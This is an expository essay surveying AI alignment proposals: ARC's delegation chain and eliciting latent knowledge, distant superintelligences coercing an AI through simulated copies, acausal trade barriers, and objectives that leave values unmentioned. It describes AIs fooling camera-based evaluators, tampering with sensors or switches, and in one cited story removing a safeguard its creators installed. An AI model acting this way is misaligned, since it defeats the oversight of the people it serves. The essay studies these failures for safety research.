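The proposal relies on *eliciting latent knowledge*, which means getting an AI to report facts that it uses in its predictions but that its sensors don't show. ARC's example is an AI that guards a diamond in a building with sensors and machinery. Part of the AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the sequence with the best rating. A plan that let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera could get a perfect rating. But the AI can predict that video only by taking the picture into account, so it already has the information that would lower the rating. If it honestly answered "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", people could reject the plan without understanding how it worked.

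Nobody knows how to guarantee honest answers, though the delegation proposal assumes that someone has found a way. People can train the AI on cases simple enough for them to check, but the AI could answer those correctly either by reporting what it has worked out about the room or by predicting what a person would conclude from the video. The two approaches give different answers only when the video would fool people, much as the AI could earn the reward without a real apricot only once it could make fakes. Christiano and colleagues found a possible failure in every training method they considered, and Christiano gave about a 50% chance that some method works even in the worst case.

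It needs only a *narrow* version, in which the AI answers questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer for anyone who knows what happened. For example, if Bob picks 7 as a random number, people have no explanation except chance, so the AI may call it chance even if tiny machines in Bob's brain influenced the choice. But if Bob says the capital of France is Paris, people assume he remembers it. If a machine had replaced his memory and supplied the answer, the AI would be plainly wrong to say he learned it at school.

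This restriction rules out asking the AI how good an action's consequences would be. The answer might depend on ideas that nobody has yet, such as how to decide whether an alien form of life matters morally. The restriction still allows questions such as "Did I eat today?" and "Is that really my brother?"

### From tomorrow to the far future

The AI considers many actions, each leading to a different possible world. Most of these worlds contain people who could take over the decision. In ARC's example, one candidate is you tomorrow if the AI locks the door tonight, and another is you tomorrow if it doesn't. You question the AI about what happened to each candidate. If one missed a meal and the other didn't, you would probably choose the one who ate. You don't try to work out the long-run effects of your choice.

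Your favourite candidate, H₁, then chooses the next delegate from the same set of possible worlds. H₁ doesn't exist yet, so the AI has to predict the choice. If Uₙ(h) is how much delegate Hₙ would like candidate h to decide next, the rule is

Hₙ₊₁ = the candidate h with the highest Uₙ(h)

After many rounds, the AI takes the action available today that it predicts the last delegate would like most.

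The default delegate is yourself in the near future, because you have reason to trust someone so similar to you. You could also choose somebody else, for example if you were about to die or thought another person would decide more wisely. The hope is that the delegates gradually learn more, until they can judge things you can't.

In an invented example, a farmer called Ruth asks her AI to get rid of some drums of old solvent. It could bury them for free or pay for a noisy lorry to take them away. Buried drums would start leaking into the village's wells after 40 years. If the AI only maximised Ruth's rating of the next 24 hours, it would bury the drums, because her day would be slightly better without the lorry.

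Under the proposal, Ruth also chooses who decides next. A real chain might have thousands of one-day steps, but this one has three delegates:

1. Ruth chooses herself as she would be tomorrow after a meal and a good night's sleep. This delegate knows no more about solvent than Ruth does.
2. Tomorrow's Ruth chooses a Ruth several years older who has studied soil and water. This delegate knows that the drums will leak but isn't sure how much a harm 40 years away should count.
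3. The second delegate chooses a still older Ruth who has thought about that question for years. The AI predicts that she would rate burial 0.1 and removal 0.9.

The AI calls the lorry today because of the leak, even though Ruth never considers the leak and nobody gave the AI a rule about groundwater.

The 24-hour limit applies only to what each person judges. The AI's objective extends as far as the last delegate's concerns, so the AI has reason to make long-term plans and gather resources. Christiano and colleagues intend this, because they want the AI to keep people safe, gain influence on their behalf and wait for them to decide how to use it. BoMAI's safety argument doesn't apply here because it depends on the AI having nothing to gain outside its room. An AI that misjudged the chain could pursue the wrong distant goal with all the resources it had gathered.

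ARC argues that the AI mostly doesn't need to predict a distant person's opinions in detail, because people with almost any values will want to be alive and have options. Ruth's AI might call the lorry simply because a clean field leaves later Ruths more choices. An AI that sought power for itself would also have to plan for resources that later copies of it would use, so the chain should require little reasoning beyond that. The argument assumes that keeping people safe is fairly easy even while the AI competes for influence, and that people are content for the AI to wait while they decide what they want.

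### Christiano's earlier definition

EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* uses the term to mean specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance as whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) had already tried to define such a goal precisely. His definition places a mathematical model of one person's brain in an imaginary environment with an unlimited computer. The simulated person can think for as long as they like, create companions and run any program before outputting a number. The AI tries to make that number as high as possible.

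Nobody has to run this simulation, because the AI would only need to reason about what the person would probably output. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares the definition to the number of primes below some enormous number, which is easy to define but very hard to calculate. Christiano thought this was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results, though he didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

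Readers found several difficulties when he announced the idea in *Formalizing value extrapolation*, including whether the AI could learn anything useful from the definition. Suppose the designers replace the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a short code that identifies the data but can't feasibly be reversed. The definition could begin with a search for the matching data, so it would still refer to the same person. The designers could say that this person would probably object to torture, but an AI that had only the definition couldn't work this out. The designers' ability to reason about the simulated person therefore doesn't show that the AI can.

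Other difficulties concerned the simulated person. Christiano acknowledged that a simulated person with an infinitely powerful computer would realise they were hypothetical, and might then change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter. One reader pointed out that if people's real values are partly selfish, the simulated people might direct the AI to serve them instead of the living. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* adds that even the choice of what to simulate involves ethics. For example, hunger makes people less charitable, but it may also be part of why they sympathise with others who suffer.

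When a reader asked in 2021 why he had changed the definition, Christiano gave three reasons. An AI could be capable of gaining power without being able to reason about a definition as abstract as the old one. The old definition also relied on people in circumstances unlike real life, who might reach bad conclusions. And it required answers about mathematics too complex for people to check, which realistic methods of eliciting knowledge probably couldn't provide. The new definition mostly requires easy predictions about people living in the real world, and predictions that any power-seeking AI would need to make anyway.

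The change introduces a problem that the simulated thinker didn't have. Ideally, the AI would ask each delegate only about their own future. But a delegate 30 years from now may discover, too late to fix it, that the AI failed to gather the resources they need. The AI has to use that predicted disappointment as a reason to act differently today, which would lead to a different future. A delegate who understood this might claim to be satisfied, because otherwise they and their world would never exist. Christiano said it wasn't clear how to handle this.

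### Small errors along the chain

Each delegate may choose a slightly worse successor, who then makes the next choice. If every one-day step had a 0.1% chance of an unnoticed mistake, a year-long chain would have about a 31% chance of containing at least one, and a ten-year chain would have about a 97% chance. Later delegates might correct some mistakes, but a mistake that changed their values could make them less likely to want to correct it.

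Christiano and colleagues consider this risk reasonable to take and more or less unavoidable. People already make choices every day that affect who they will be tomorrow, and they have no other way to reach good conclusions in the end. With the AI's help, they could still change as slowly and carefully as before.

The comparison with ordinary life is fair if a person always chooses something close to an ordinary tomorrow. It is weaker when the AI searches a huge number of possible worlds for the candidate the person likes best, because that candidate's faults may be unusually hard to see. ARC's report notes this possibility and suggests that choosing a range of candidates might sometimes be better than choosing one.

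Even honest answers might not lead to a single correct choice. One critic argued that people can reach different judgements depending on how they learn the same facts, so no particular judgement is the one they would make if they knew everything. ARC's side replied that the AI only has to avoid answers that are unambiguously bad. The critic still worried that people themselves might make catastrophic judgements, especially if the AI's search pushes its plans toward the limits of what people can judge.

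### Influence that takes longer than a day to notice

After 24 hours, a person can tell whether they have eaten and whether they have been shot, but they may not be able to tell that a conversation has started to change their values. In ARC's example, a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips shows someone a ten-second advertisement, and five years later the viewer decides to devote their life to making paperclips. The viewer never notices anything wrong, and narrow questions wouldn't reveal the cause, because people don't understand how the advertisement worked.

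Christiano and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require anyone to detect the manipulation. The viewer could have seen many other advertisements that day and wouldn't have cared which. Suppose there were 1,000 possible advertisements, and the AI predicts that after seeing any of 999 of them, the viewer would consider a life of making paperclips a waste. The AI would then give little weight to the one version of the viewer who disagrees. This works because manipulation is rare unless somebody selects for it.

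But unusual conclusions can also have good causes. In ARC's example, most possible atmospheres would slowly drive people mad, so an average over all of them would favour the conclusions of mad people. ARC therefore wants the AI to give more weight to conditions like those in which people have historically lived. Similarly, if only one in 1,000 possible versions of a person hears a sound argument, averaging might discard that version's conclusion along with that of the marketer's victim.

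The AI also has to work out what would have happened if the marketer had acted differently, which may be much harder than predicting what will happen. The authors describe the whole approach as their current best guess.

The AI might manipulate people itself, like Hibbard's agent that changes people to make them easier to satisfy. ARC's answer, which resembles Hibbard's, is that the person who evaluates a world should not live in it. However, people may prefer their own world to any alternative, and Christiano acknowledged that this could distort their evaluations.

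### Outsiders and unwanted values

Ruth's AI could also leave the drums on a neighbour's land, where they would leak within a week. Her next 24 hours would go just as well. The chain would give the AI a reason to protect the neighbour only if Ruth or a later delegate cared about his loss. A late objection could still prevent the harm, because the AI predicts the last delegate's view before it acts.

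Christiano and colleagues discuss a single person for simplicity, and say almost the same account applies to an AI acting for a group, such as a family or a company. Including the neighbour in the group would give him a say, but someone would have to decide who belongs and how to combine the members' choices. Christiano and colleagues also imagine that other people have AIs of their own. The neighbour's protection would then depend on having an AI that could counter Ruth's, so this would do little for animals or for people without an AI.

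Another reader was concerned about people who have desires they would rather not have and people who want to hurt others to get ahead. Delegation may help the first group. Someone who wants to stop gambling can choose a tomorrow in which they didn't gamble, and let their future self decide next. It doesn't help with someone who is happy to be cruel, because they can choose delegates who are cruel too. The proposal assumes that the people in the chain are "basically reasonable", which excludes the hardest cases.

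### What ARC has said since

In the 2021 discussion, Christiano said the sketch was mainly meant to find out whether narrow answers would be useful enough to pursue. It had made ARC more confident that they would be. ARC later gave a simpler account of how it would use a solution. It would train an AI on how much people like its proposed actions once they know the relevant facts. This is closer to approving single actions than to building a chain of delegates.

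The Alignment Research Center also offered prizes for methods of eliciting latent knowledge. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, but most entries explored approaches it had already considered.

ARC's research has since moved toward explaining how neural networks produce their behaviour. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) describes the wider aim as intent alignment, which concerns what an AI system is trying to do. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), its returning executive director plans to spend six months mainly on finding such explanations and using them to detect and correct misaligned behaviour. This work could eventually help people get the honest answers that the chain depends on. Christiano and his co-authors had hoped to write about the chain in much more detail, but the director's description of ARC's priorities doesn't include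 it.

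## Keeping distant minds out of an agent's reasoning

Some AI safety researchers argue that possibilities nobody can check could change what an agent does, because a capable agent may reason about them. For example, nobody can visit a civilisation so distant that its signals will never arrive, or step outside a simulation to check whether they are in one. These cases differ from a flooded cellar that a camera in the hall can't show, since somebody can go downstairs and look.

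### How copies could mislead an agent

Yudkowsky sets out the argument in Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*. The argument concerns agents whose objectives refer to the causes of their sense data. One example is an AI that aims to do what its programmers really want and takes the programmers to be whoever causes the keystrokes it receives. Hibbard's model-based utility functions and the goal of putting a real apricot on the plate also refer to causes, in both cases to prevent sensor tampering.

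Suppose a superintelligence in a distant galaxy runs many copies of this AI and sends each one the same keystrokes that the AI on Earth receives. The AI on Earth can't tell whether it is the original. If there are enough copies, the most probable cause of its keystrokes is the distant computer, and its most probable "programmers" are characters that the superintelligence controls. These characters have to type what the real programmers type, but they can want anything. The AI on Earth reasons as its copies do, so it carries out the characters' wishes.

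The AI on Earth misleads itself by predicting what a distant mind would do, even though nothing travels between the two places. The distant mind may find the copies worth running because they take few resources compared with everything the AI might one day control. It would do even better if the AI merely expected copies that nobody ran, but an AI that was good at such predictions would predict that nobody would run them.

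Yudkowsky expects the attack to work by default under three conditions. First, the AI's explanation of its sense data allows for the possibility that it is a copy. Second, new beliefs about its surroundings can redirect its objective. Third, it expects distant superintelligences to care what happens here and to use a *logical decision theory*, which means they choose as if their choice also determined others' correct predictions of it.

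The problem remains even if the objective covers only a small region. "Keep this bedroom warm" refers to whatever causes a temperature reading, and the bedroom could be part of the simulation.

### Counting the copies

The argument depends on how an agent should divide its belief between being the original and being a copy. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), the philosopher Adam Elga argues that if Dr. Evil learns that he has an exact duplicate, he should consider himself equally likely to be the original or the duplicate. By the same principle, an agent that knows of N perfect copies of itself should assign a probability of 1/(N + 1) to being the original.

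An AI would not know that the copies exist. Suppose it initially gives a probability q of 1% to there being N copies. If it counts every possible version of itself equally, a world with more copies gains weight, and the probability that it is a copy is qN ÷ (1 + qN). If it instead keeps the probability that copies exist at 1% and divides that 1% equally among the original and its copies, the probability that it is a copy is qN ÷ (N + 1).

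| Number of copies | Chance of being a copy if they certainly exist | If they are 1% likely and more copies add weight | If they are 1% likely and more copies add no weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 9 | 90% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 999 | 99.9% | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| 999,999 | 99.9999% | 99.99% | 1.0% |

With the first method, a distant mind can overcome the AI's doubts by running more copies, while with the second, the chance never exceeds the original 1%. Elga's principle doesn't settle which method is right, because it only covers how to divide belief among individuals in the same world.

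Philosophers also dispute the principle itself. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects that such principles usually treat uncertainty as known risk. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022) argue that Elga's derivation assumes its conclusion. Thomas (2021), in *Simulation expectation*, argues that we are probably in a simulation, but denies that discovering many simulations must make this more likely.

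AIXI doesn't count copies in either way, because it weights programs by their length. Christiano pointed out in the discussion under Yudkowsky's article that some fairly short programs predict the agent's observations while ignoring simulations. These programs keep some weight however many copies there are, which limits AIXI's confidence that it is in a simulation.

### Excluding the subject

Yudkowsky's first response is to build the AI so that it doesn't think about distant superintelligences at all. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* lists other dangers this would avoid. An AI that modelled a hostile mind in detail might in effect be running that mind, which could then escape from the model. The AI might also give in to blackmail it predicted such a mind would attempt. If it modelled an alien civilisation closely enough, the simulated aliens might be conscious and suffer.

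According to the article, excluding distant minds has little downside, since no known task requires an AI to consider them unless the AI is meant to act with full autonomy. A wider exclusion would also cover human minds. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that is allowed to model minds only in approved, simple ways but can still become extremely good at understanding materials and technology.

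Yudkowsky later returned to the idea in a work of fiction that includes a list of design principles for a limited AI. The list, reposted as *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, recommends that the AI learn only what its task requires and keep subjects separate. An AI designing a tool for handling molecules, for example, shouldn't reason about its operators. The designers would specify which subjects the AI may consider rather than list every forbidden one.

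This approach restricts what the agent thinks about, whereas a local objective restricts what it values. It is also harder to maintain in an agent that reasons about many subjects. Arbital's example is the Fermi paradox, the question of why we see no sign of other civilisations when the universe seems to have room for so many. An AI helping astronomers with this question could be reasoning about distant minds within a few steps. Christiano thought it "pretty futile" to keep sophisticated AI systems from considering scenarios that people can imagine, and was much more optimistic about preventing the harm by straightforward means.

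*For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that the exclusion could itself give an AI a reason to remove it. In the paper's story, a limited AI reads Vernor Vinge's *True Names*, in which hackers pursue a bandit who may not be on Earth. The AI begins to wonder whether its creators are who they seem to be, and notices that it can't think about distant superintelligences. Its creators probably installed this block to protect it. But a hostile mind that had already deceived the AI would want the same block, so the AI removes it to make sure it hasn't been deceived.

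The essay concludes that designers should instead make the AI's reasoning robust to this kind of manipulation, though its author admits to not knowing how. The argument depends on one invented scenario, in which the AI can inspect and rewrite its own thinking. That ability is plausible for the self-improving AI in the story, but a system whose knowledge is limited to chemistry would be much less likely to read the novel or find the block.

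### Relying on a direct signal

Yudkowsky's second response is to avoid designs in which a change in the AI's beliefs about its surroundings is enough to cause a catastrophe. At least one check should depend on a direct sense event, such as a signal from a switch the programmers can press. A distant superintelligence might affect what the AI believes about the person at the switch, but it can't press the switch on Earth.

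This is a restriction by sensor. If the AI may act only when the signal reads 1, it doesn't matter who the AI thinks sent it. But this brings back sensor tampering, since the AI can gain by pressing the switch itself or overwriting the signal, so designers would have to protect the switch from the AI.

A direct signal also gives less protection when the AI acts on predictions of later signals. David Matolcsi illustrates this in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*. In his story, humanity is deciding whether to go to war with a neighbouring alien civilisation or give in to its demands, and asks an honest oracle which choice humanity's president will approve of ten years from now. The oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation run by minds who favour the aliens. It expects them to show it a president who approves if it recommends giving in and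 disapproves if it recommends war.

Suppose the real president would approve with probability 90% after a war and 20% after giving in, and the oracle is 99% sure it is in such a simulation. It then predicts approval with probability 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.9% after a war and 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 99.2% after giving in. Its advice therefore serves the simulators, even though it predicts only observable outcomes.

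### Learning from failed predictions

If the oracle is really on Earth, events will eventually contradict its predictions of interference. Christiano distinguished a mild form of the problem, in which the AI makes a few errors and people correct them, from a severe form, in which the AI is so sure it is in a simulation that it could make tens of thousands of errors. He considered the severe form a failure of learning. An AI that has wrongly predicted interference a hundred times should start to expect none.

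For example, suppose an AI is 99.999% sure that it is in a simulation whose owners interfere after half of its decisions. Each decision without interference halves the odds, so after 17 such decisions the AI would think a simulation slightly less likely than not. Learning this way works well if each prediction covers the next minute, but not if it covers the next ten years. Even in the mild form, as Christiano noted, many parts of a system could make the same error at once, before anyone had time to correct it.

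The simulators might also prevent this learning. In a discussion quoted in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Wei Dai suggested that they could stop each copy of the AI some time after interfering and start another with an up-to-date, undisturbed history. An uneventful past would then be no evidence against being in a simulation. The essay argues in response that the simulators would interfere only at important moments, which should become rarer, so the AI should eventually learn that nobody is interfering, though this could take many years.

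In another reply under Yudkowsky's article, a commenter argued that if a distant mind really does run millions of copies of the AI, the AI may be right to believe it is probably a copy. A method that removes only false beliefs would then leave this one in place.

Matolcsi answers that the AI should weigh each possibility by how much its decision matters there. Suppose an AI is 99.9% sure that it is in a small simulation, but its decision would matter a million times more in the real world. The real world then gets a weight of 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 and the simulation gets about 1, so the AI acts as if it were in the real world.

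An AI that values only its own signal can't reason this way, because a reading of 1 is worth the same to it in either place. Restricting the objective to the signal protects the AI from false beliefs about its programmers, but also removes its reason to prioritize the real world.

### Acausal trade and Armstrong's barrier

*"Fully" acausal trade* (Armstrong, 2019) describes acausal trade as a deal between two agents that can't affect each other causally. Each agent works out what the other wants and how it reasons, then does something for the other because it expects the same reasoning to lead the other to return the favour. The agents exchange no messages, so neither BoMAI's sealed room nor Turner's divided universe would physically prevent such a deal.

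In *Acausal trade barriers*, Armstrong proposed a way to remove the incentive. His example has two agents, Clippy, whose utility p is the number of paperclips, and Stapley, whose utility s is the number of staples. They are in separate places but otherwise identical. Each can make one of the items it values, or ten of the items the other values. Because they reason identically, each expects the other to make the same kind of choice. Each gets ten of the items it values if they both cooperate and one if they both defect, so they cooperate.

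Armstrong then supposes that some event X switches Clippy on. X is almost certain to happen, but there is a tiny chance that it won't, as with the unstable gas in his proposal for low-impact AI. He replaces Clippy's utility with

p′ = p − E(p | not X)

where the last term is the number of paperclips one would expect if Clippy had never come on. Stapley gets a corresponding utility s′, with its own switch-on event.

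| What both agents do | Paperclips | Paperclips expected without Clippy | Clippy's new utility p′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Stapley can't know whether Clippy was activated, so if Stapley cooperates, it makes ten paperclips either way. Clippy gets no credit for those ten, so it prefers to make one paperclip itself. The new objective is local in an unusual sense, since it counts paperclips made anywhere but credits Clippy only with the difference its activation makes.

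One reader worried that Clippy might replace other paperclip makers with its own machines to claim their output. The formula seems to handle this case. If a factory would have made 100 paperclips without Clippy, taking it over and making the same 100 adds nothing to p′. Another reader asked how the result differed from giving Clippy a decision theory that considers only what its actions cause. The reply was that an agent might not keep such a decision theory, whereas the new utility could work with a stable one and might block some trades but allow others.

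The barrier fails against partners that can check whether Clippy exists, as another reader noted. It also fails if Clippy is in a simulation, because X then happens inside the simulation and the simulators can respond to it. A designer could multiply the utility of each possible world by a factor close to 1 for worlds that follow known physics and much lower for apparent simulations. Clippy would then have less reason to please simulators, but it would make worse decisions if it were in a simulation.

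### Doubts about the whole subject

All of this is speculation supported by thought experiments, and even its contributors have strong reservations. Armstrong said he was still "quite confused by acausal trade" and had replaced it with a simpler problem he understood better. In *Acausal trade: being unusual*, he stressed that the supposed partners know nothing specific about each other and have only a statistical picture of what might exist. A commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* thought it seriously misleading to describe two such agents as modelling each other.

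*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* lists what a distant civilisation would need in order to influence an agent that, like AIXI, favours short programs. Its universe would need simple laws and would have to produce intelligent life fairly quickly. The civilisation would need enormous computing power, a strong desire to influence other universes, and perhaps a way to coordinate with rivals trying to do the same. The agent would also have to be able to reason about that civilisation. According to the essay, the argument has no obvious logical flaw but probably fails in practice.

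Matolcsi thinks that probably none of this matters in the real world, at least in the medium term, because an honest oracle is hard to build and risky to rely on for more ordinary reasons. Christiano sympathised with AI researchers who considered the subject a distraction while more pressing problems remained unsolved. A commenter on Arbital's proposal to exclude the subject found the danger of simulating a hostile mind "really unconcerning", and warned that raising such weak worries would make people dismiss better-supported ones that also sound strange. The reply was that this would indeed not be a good place to start with sceptics, but that an AI designed to use only a fraction of its abilities would still be in danger from a hostile mind inside it that had no such limits.

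## Aims that a restricted agent gives up

Most of the proposals so far treat an agent's indifference to distant or hidden things as a safety feature. People care about such things. They want their friends to be well even when they are out of contact, and many plan for what will happen after they die. An agent that values only what it observes nearby or soon doesn't share these aims, so someone else has to pursue them.

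### Caring about what one will never observe

The philosopher Robert Nozick described the best-known test of such aims in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). You float in a tank while a machine, in effect a delusion box for people, stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose any experiences you want in advance, and once inside you don't know that they are artificial. Nozick expected most people to refuse to spend their lives there.

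Philosophers have mainly used the example against *hedonism*, the view that only pleasure is good for a person in itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that the example applies equally to any theory on which a person's well-being depends only on how their experiences feel.

Peter de Blanc's *The Domain of Your Utility Function* (2009) discusses whether a utility function has to concern the agent's own perceptions. One reader proposed an example in which your best friend is dying and you have two pills. If he swallows Pill A, he recovers, but you will believe for the rest of your life that he died, and you will never meet him again. If you swallow Pill B, he dies, but you will believe that he recovered and moved to another planet, and you will sometimes hallucinate pleasant conversations with him. Someone who cared only about their own future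 experiences would take Pill B. The reader presumed that people would choose Pill A.

The other example is an offer of $100 to kill someone. A drug or hypnosis would then erase your memory of the killing, and you could never find out about it. If only your later perceptions count, you gain $100 and lose nothing. Other readers pointed out that people give up no actual money when they refuse such an offer in conversation, and one of them knew people who would probably accept $100,000. Another said he wouldn't trust anyone who made the offer. What people say about this case is therefore weak evidence of what they would do.

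Yudkowsky's *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008) describes a spaceship that leaves for a distant group of galaxies at almost the speed of light. By the time its passengers arrive and found a colony, the expansion of the universe will prevent any message from ever reaching Earth. Yudkowsky asks whether the launch is worth the effort for the sake of the future colonists. He argues that we should believe the ship continues to exist, because well-tested laws of physics imply it, and a ship that vanished once it was beyond contact would require an extra law. His later essay *The Fabric of Real Things* calls the claim that the ship still exists true but untestable.

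One reader replied that he could deny the existence of everything beyond his reach and still expect the same experiences as Yudkowsky, so he saw no point in arguing. But they would make different decisions about paying for the launch. Another reader imagined a sealed box that tortures someone for 50 years and then destroys all the evidence, which he thought was very bad even though nobody could ever observe it. He also noted that we can't interact with our own future selves. Hunger leads a person to produce a well-fed future self, just as compassion leads them to produce a happier stranger. On this view, caring about one's own later experiences is no more natural a starting point than caring about other people's.

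People also act for the sake of outcomes they will not live to observe. Someone who gives their life to save others will observe almost nothing of the result, and a parent who buys life insurance will never see the payout.

Which of these aims an agent loses depends on how its designers restrict its objective. If the objective covers only what the agent's sensors detect, the agent has no reason to prefer Pill A. If it covers only one region, the agent gives no weight to the colonists, and if it covers only one day, the agent gives no weight to what happens to anyone next week.

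### Surveys about the experience machine

The case for such aims rests partly on how people respond to Nozick's example. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put it to 79 first-year students, and 66 preferred reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that were beside the point because they rejected some part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. In a 2018 study by Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality misread the scenario in this or a similar way, compared with 39% of the other people who chose it.

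A deeper doubt is that people who already live in reality may refuse the machine out of *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. To test this, Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked participants to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in a machine, and to say whether they would leave. Only 3 of 24 chose to leave when their real life would be in a maximum-security prison, while about half did when they would be a millionaire in Monaco.

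Weijers tried to remove the bias altogether. He described a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and must now choose one for good. Nearly all of his best experiences were in the machine. Of 77 students, 55% thought the machine was the better choice for him. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, changed the story so that the two lives were equally happy, and 73 of 81 people chose reality.

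| Choice | Who asked | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine or stay in reality | Weijers | 84% |
| Stay in the machine or wake up in prison | De Brigard | 13% |
| Stay in the machine or wake up rich in Monaco | De Brigard | 50% |
| Boris: the machine is more enjoyable | Weijers | 45% |
| Boris: both lives are equally enjoyable | Rowland | 90% |

The encyclopedia quotes the 13% without mentioning the prison, which exaggerates the effect of reversing the question. The Monaco result is a fairer comparison, and it still suggests that many people prefer whichever life they already have. But Rowland points out that De Brigard's reversal doesn't remove status quo bias, because the machine becomes the status quo. Leaving it would also mean losing every relationship the person thought they had. Basil Smith's later experiments, which Weijers discusses, suggest that this loss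 may account for part of the result.

Rowland's explanation, which fits the whole table, is that people value both pleasure and reality, and will give up reality for enough pleasure. The encyclopedia objects that Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland had asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said that it made no difference. A more serious limitation is that when two lives are equally happy, even a very slight preference for reality settles the choice, so the study shows which life people prefer but not how much happiness they would give up for it.

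In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill that provides pleasant experiences. Acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. The pill is less strange than the machine, but it also leaves people in the real world with their perceptions intact, so the result doesn't show that they would give up contact with reality.

Researchers still disagree about why people refuse. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still attributes the refusals to status quo bias and risk aversion. Weijers concluded that his least biased version gives no strong evidence for or against theories based on experience alone.

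That debate is about what makes a life good for the person who lives it. Someone deciding what an AI agent should value has a simpler question to answer, which is whether people have aims that extend beyond their own experience. Some answers that count as mistakes in the debate are useful evidence here. Nozick told his readers to ignore their duties to others, but one of the philosophers in Löhr's study replied, "I cannot ignore my husband and son." This breaks the rules of the thought experiment because the speaker's aims include two other people, not just the experience of looking after them, which the machine could have supplied perfectly.

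### Does a mind have access to anything else?

Some people argue that these aims are an illusion. De Blanc sets out their argument before attacking it. They say your decisions depend on the outside world only through the state of your mind. Whatever you use to compare two outcomes must therefore be in your mind, so you can only compare the experiences you expect to have. If you say you would die to save other people, they reply that you must expect enormous satisfaction in the moments before your death.

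De Blanc answers that this confuses your present mind, which does the calculating, with your future mind, which is one part of each future you imagine. The calculation must take place in your present mind, but it can use any feature of the imagined futures, including how many people are alive or how many of them have ice cream. The usual axioms of expected utility don't require the score to depend on the part that represents you.

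Before anyone takes either of the two pills, you can imagine both futures, one in which your friend is alive and you are grieving, and one in which he is dead and you are content. You can compare them by your friend's condition or by your own, and you have equal access to both. Your later false belief doesn't affect the comparison, because you have already made it.

One reader defended the original argument on the grounds that sense data are all any agent ever has. An agent must reconstruct the world from its perceptions before it can apply a utility function about the world, so every such function it can calculate is also a function of its perceptions. This limits the information that goes into the calculation, but the agent can still care about something it never sees. As the flooded cellar showed, it can score its own observations and actions in a way that protects that thing.

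As a milder defence, another reader suggested that people may say they would die for others because they enjoy thinking of themselves that way now. If they ever did it, it might be because the pain of losing that self-image briefly seemed worse than death. De Blanc doubted that a few moments could contain enough satisfaction to outweigh a lifetime, though he admitted he had no good source for this. The self-image defence avoids his objection because it needs only a strong feeling at the moment of choice. But it is very hard to test, since one can explain any unselfish act this way afterwards. It also doesn't explain why the thought of abandoning someone would hurt a person who cared only about experiences.

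A third reply was that de Blanc hadn't shown anything wrong with utility functions based on perception. That is true, since an agent that counts the paperclips it can see has consistent preferences, but de Blanc was disputing an argument that every agent must be like that. Designers can still build an agent that values only its perceptions. One reader expected the first fairly intelligent machines to work this way because they would be easier to build.

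### An objective that covers only some of what people value

A restricted agent may harm the things it doesn't value as well as leave them unprotected. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this in a mathematical model where a robot acts for a person but knows only part of what the person wants.

The model describes the world by L numbers, called attributes, each measuring something the person values. The person's utility U rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so only states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a lowest possible level. The robot receives an objective that depends on J of the attributes, where J < L, and it keeps changing the world to raise that objective as far as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the remaining attributes *unmentioned*.

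The simplest result is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute left out of the robot's objective ends up at its lowest level. Otherwise the robot could lower one of those attributes a little further to raise one that the objective includes, so the state wouldn't be final.

This needn't be a disaster if the lowest level is tolerable. The main theorem identifies when it is a disaster. Suppose that for every level of utility u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a *compact* set, which here means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Then for any incomplete objective and any u, however low, the robot eventually brings the person's utility down to u or below, provided that some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, if the set isn't compact for some u, the robot can pursue at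 least one incomplete objective to the limit without keeping utility below that level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a service that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, variety and the well-being of the community, but include only the first two in the objective because these are easier to measure. In their simulation, total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same eventually happens with any other pair of attributes.

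### A farm and a well

A smaller invented example has just two attributes. A robot manages the irrigation on a farm and takes its water from under a village next door. Let x be the size of the harvest and y the height of the village well above a safe level, so that a negative y means salt water is getting in. Each unit of water raises x by 1 and lowers y by 1, so x + y can't exceed 4. People value both:

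U = 2 − 2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ

Under this formula, each extra unit of harvest is worth half as much as the one before, and each unit the well loses does twice as much harm as the one before. The robot's objective covers only the farm, so its score is x.

| Harvest x (the robot's score) | Well y | People's utility U |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.38 |
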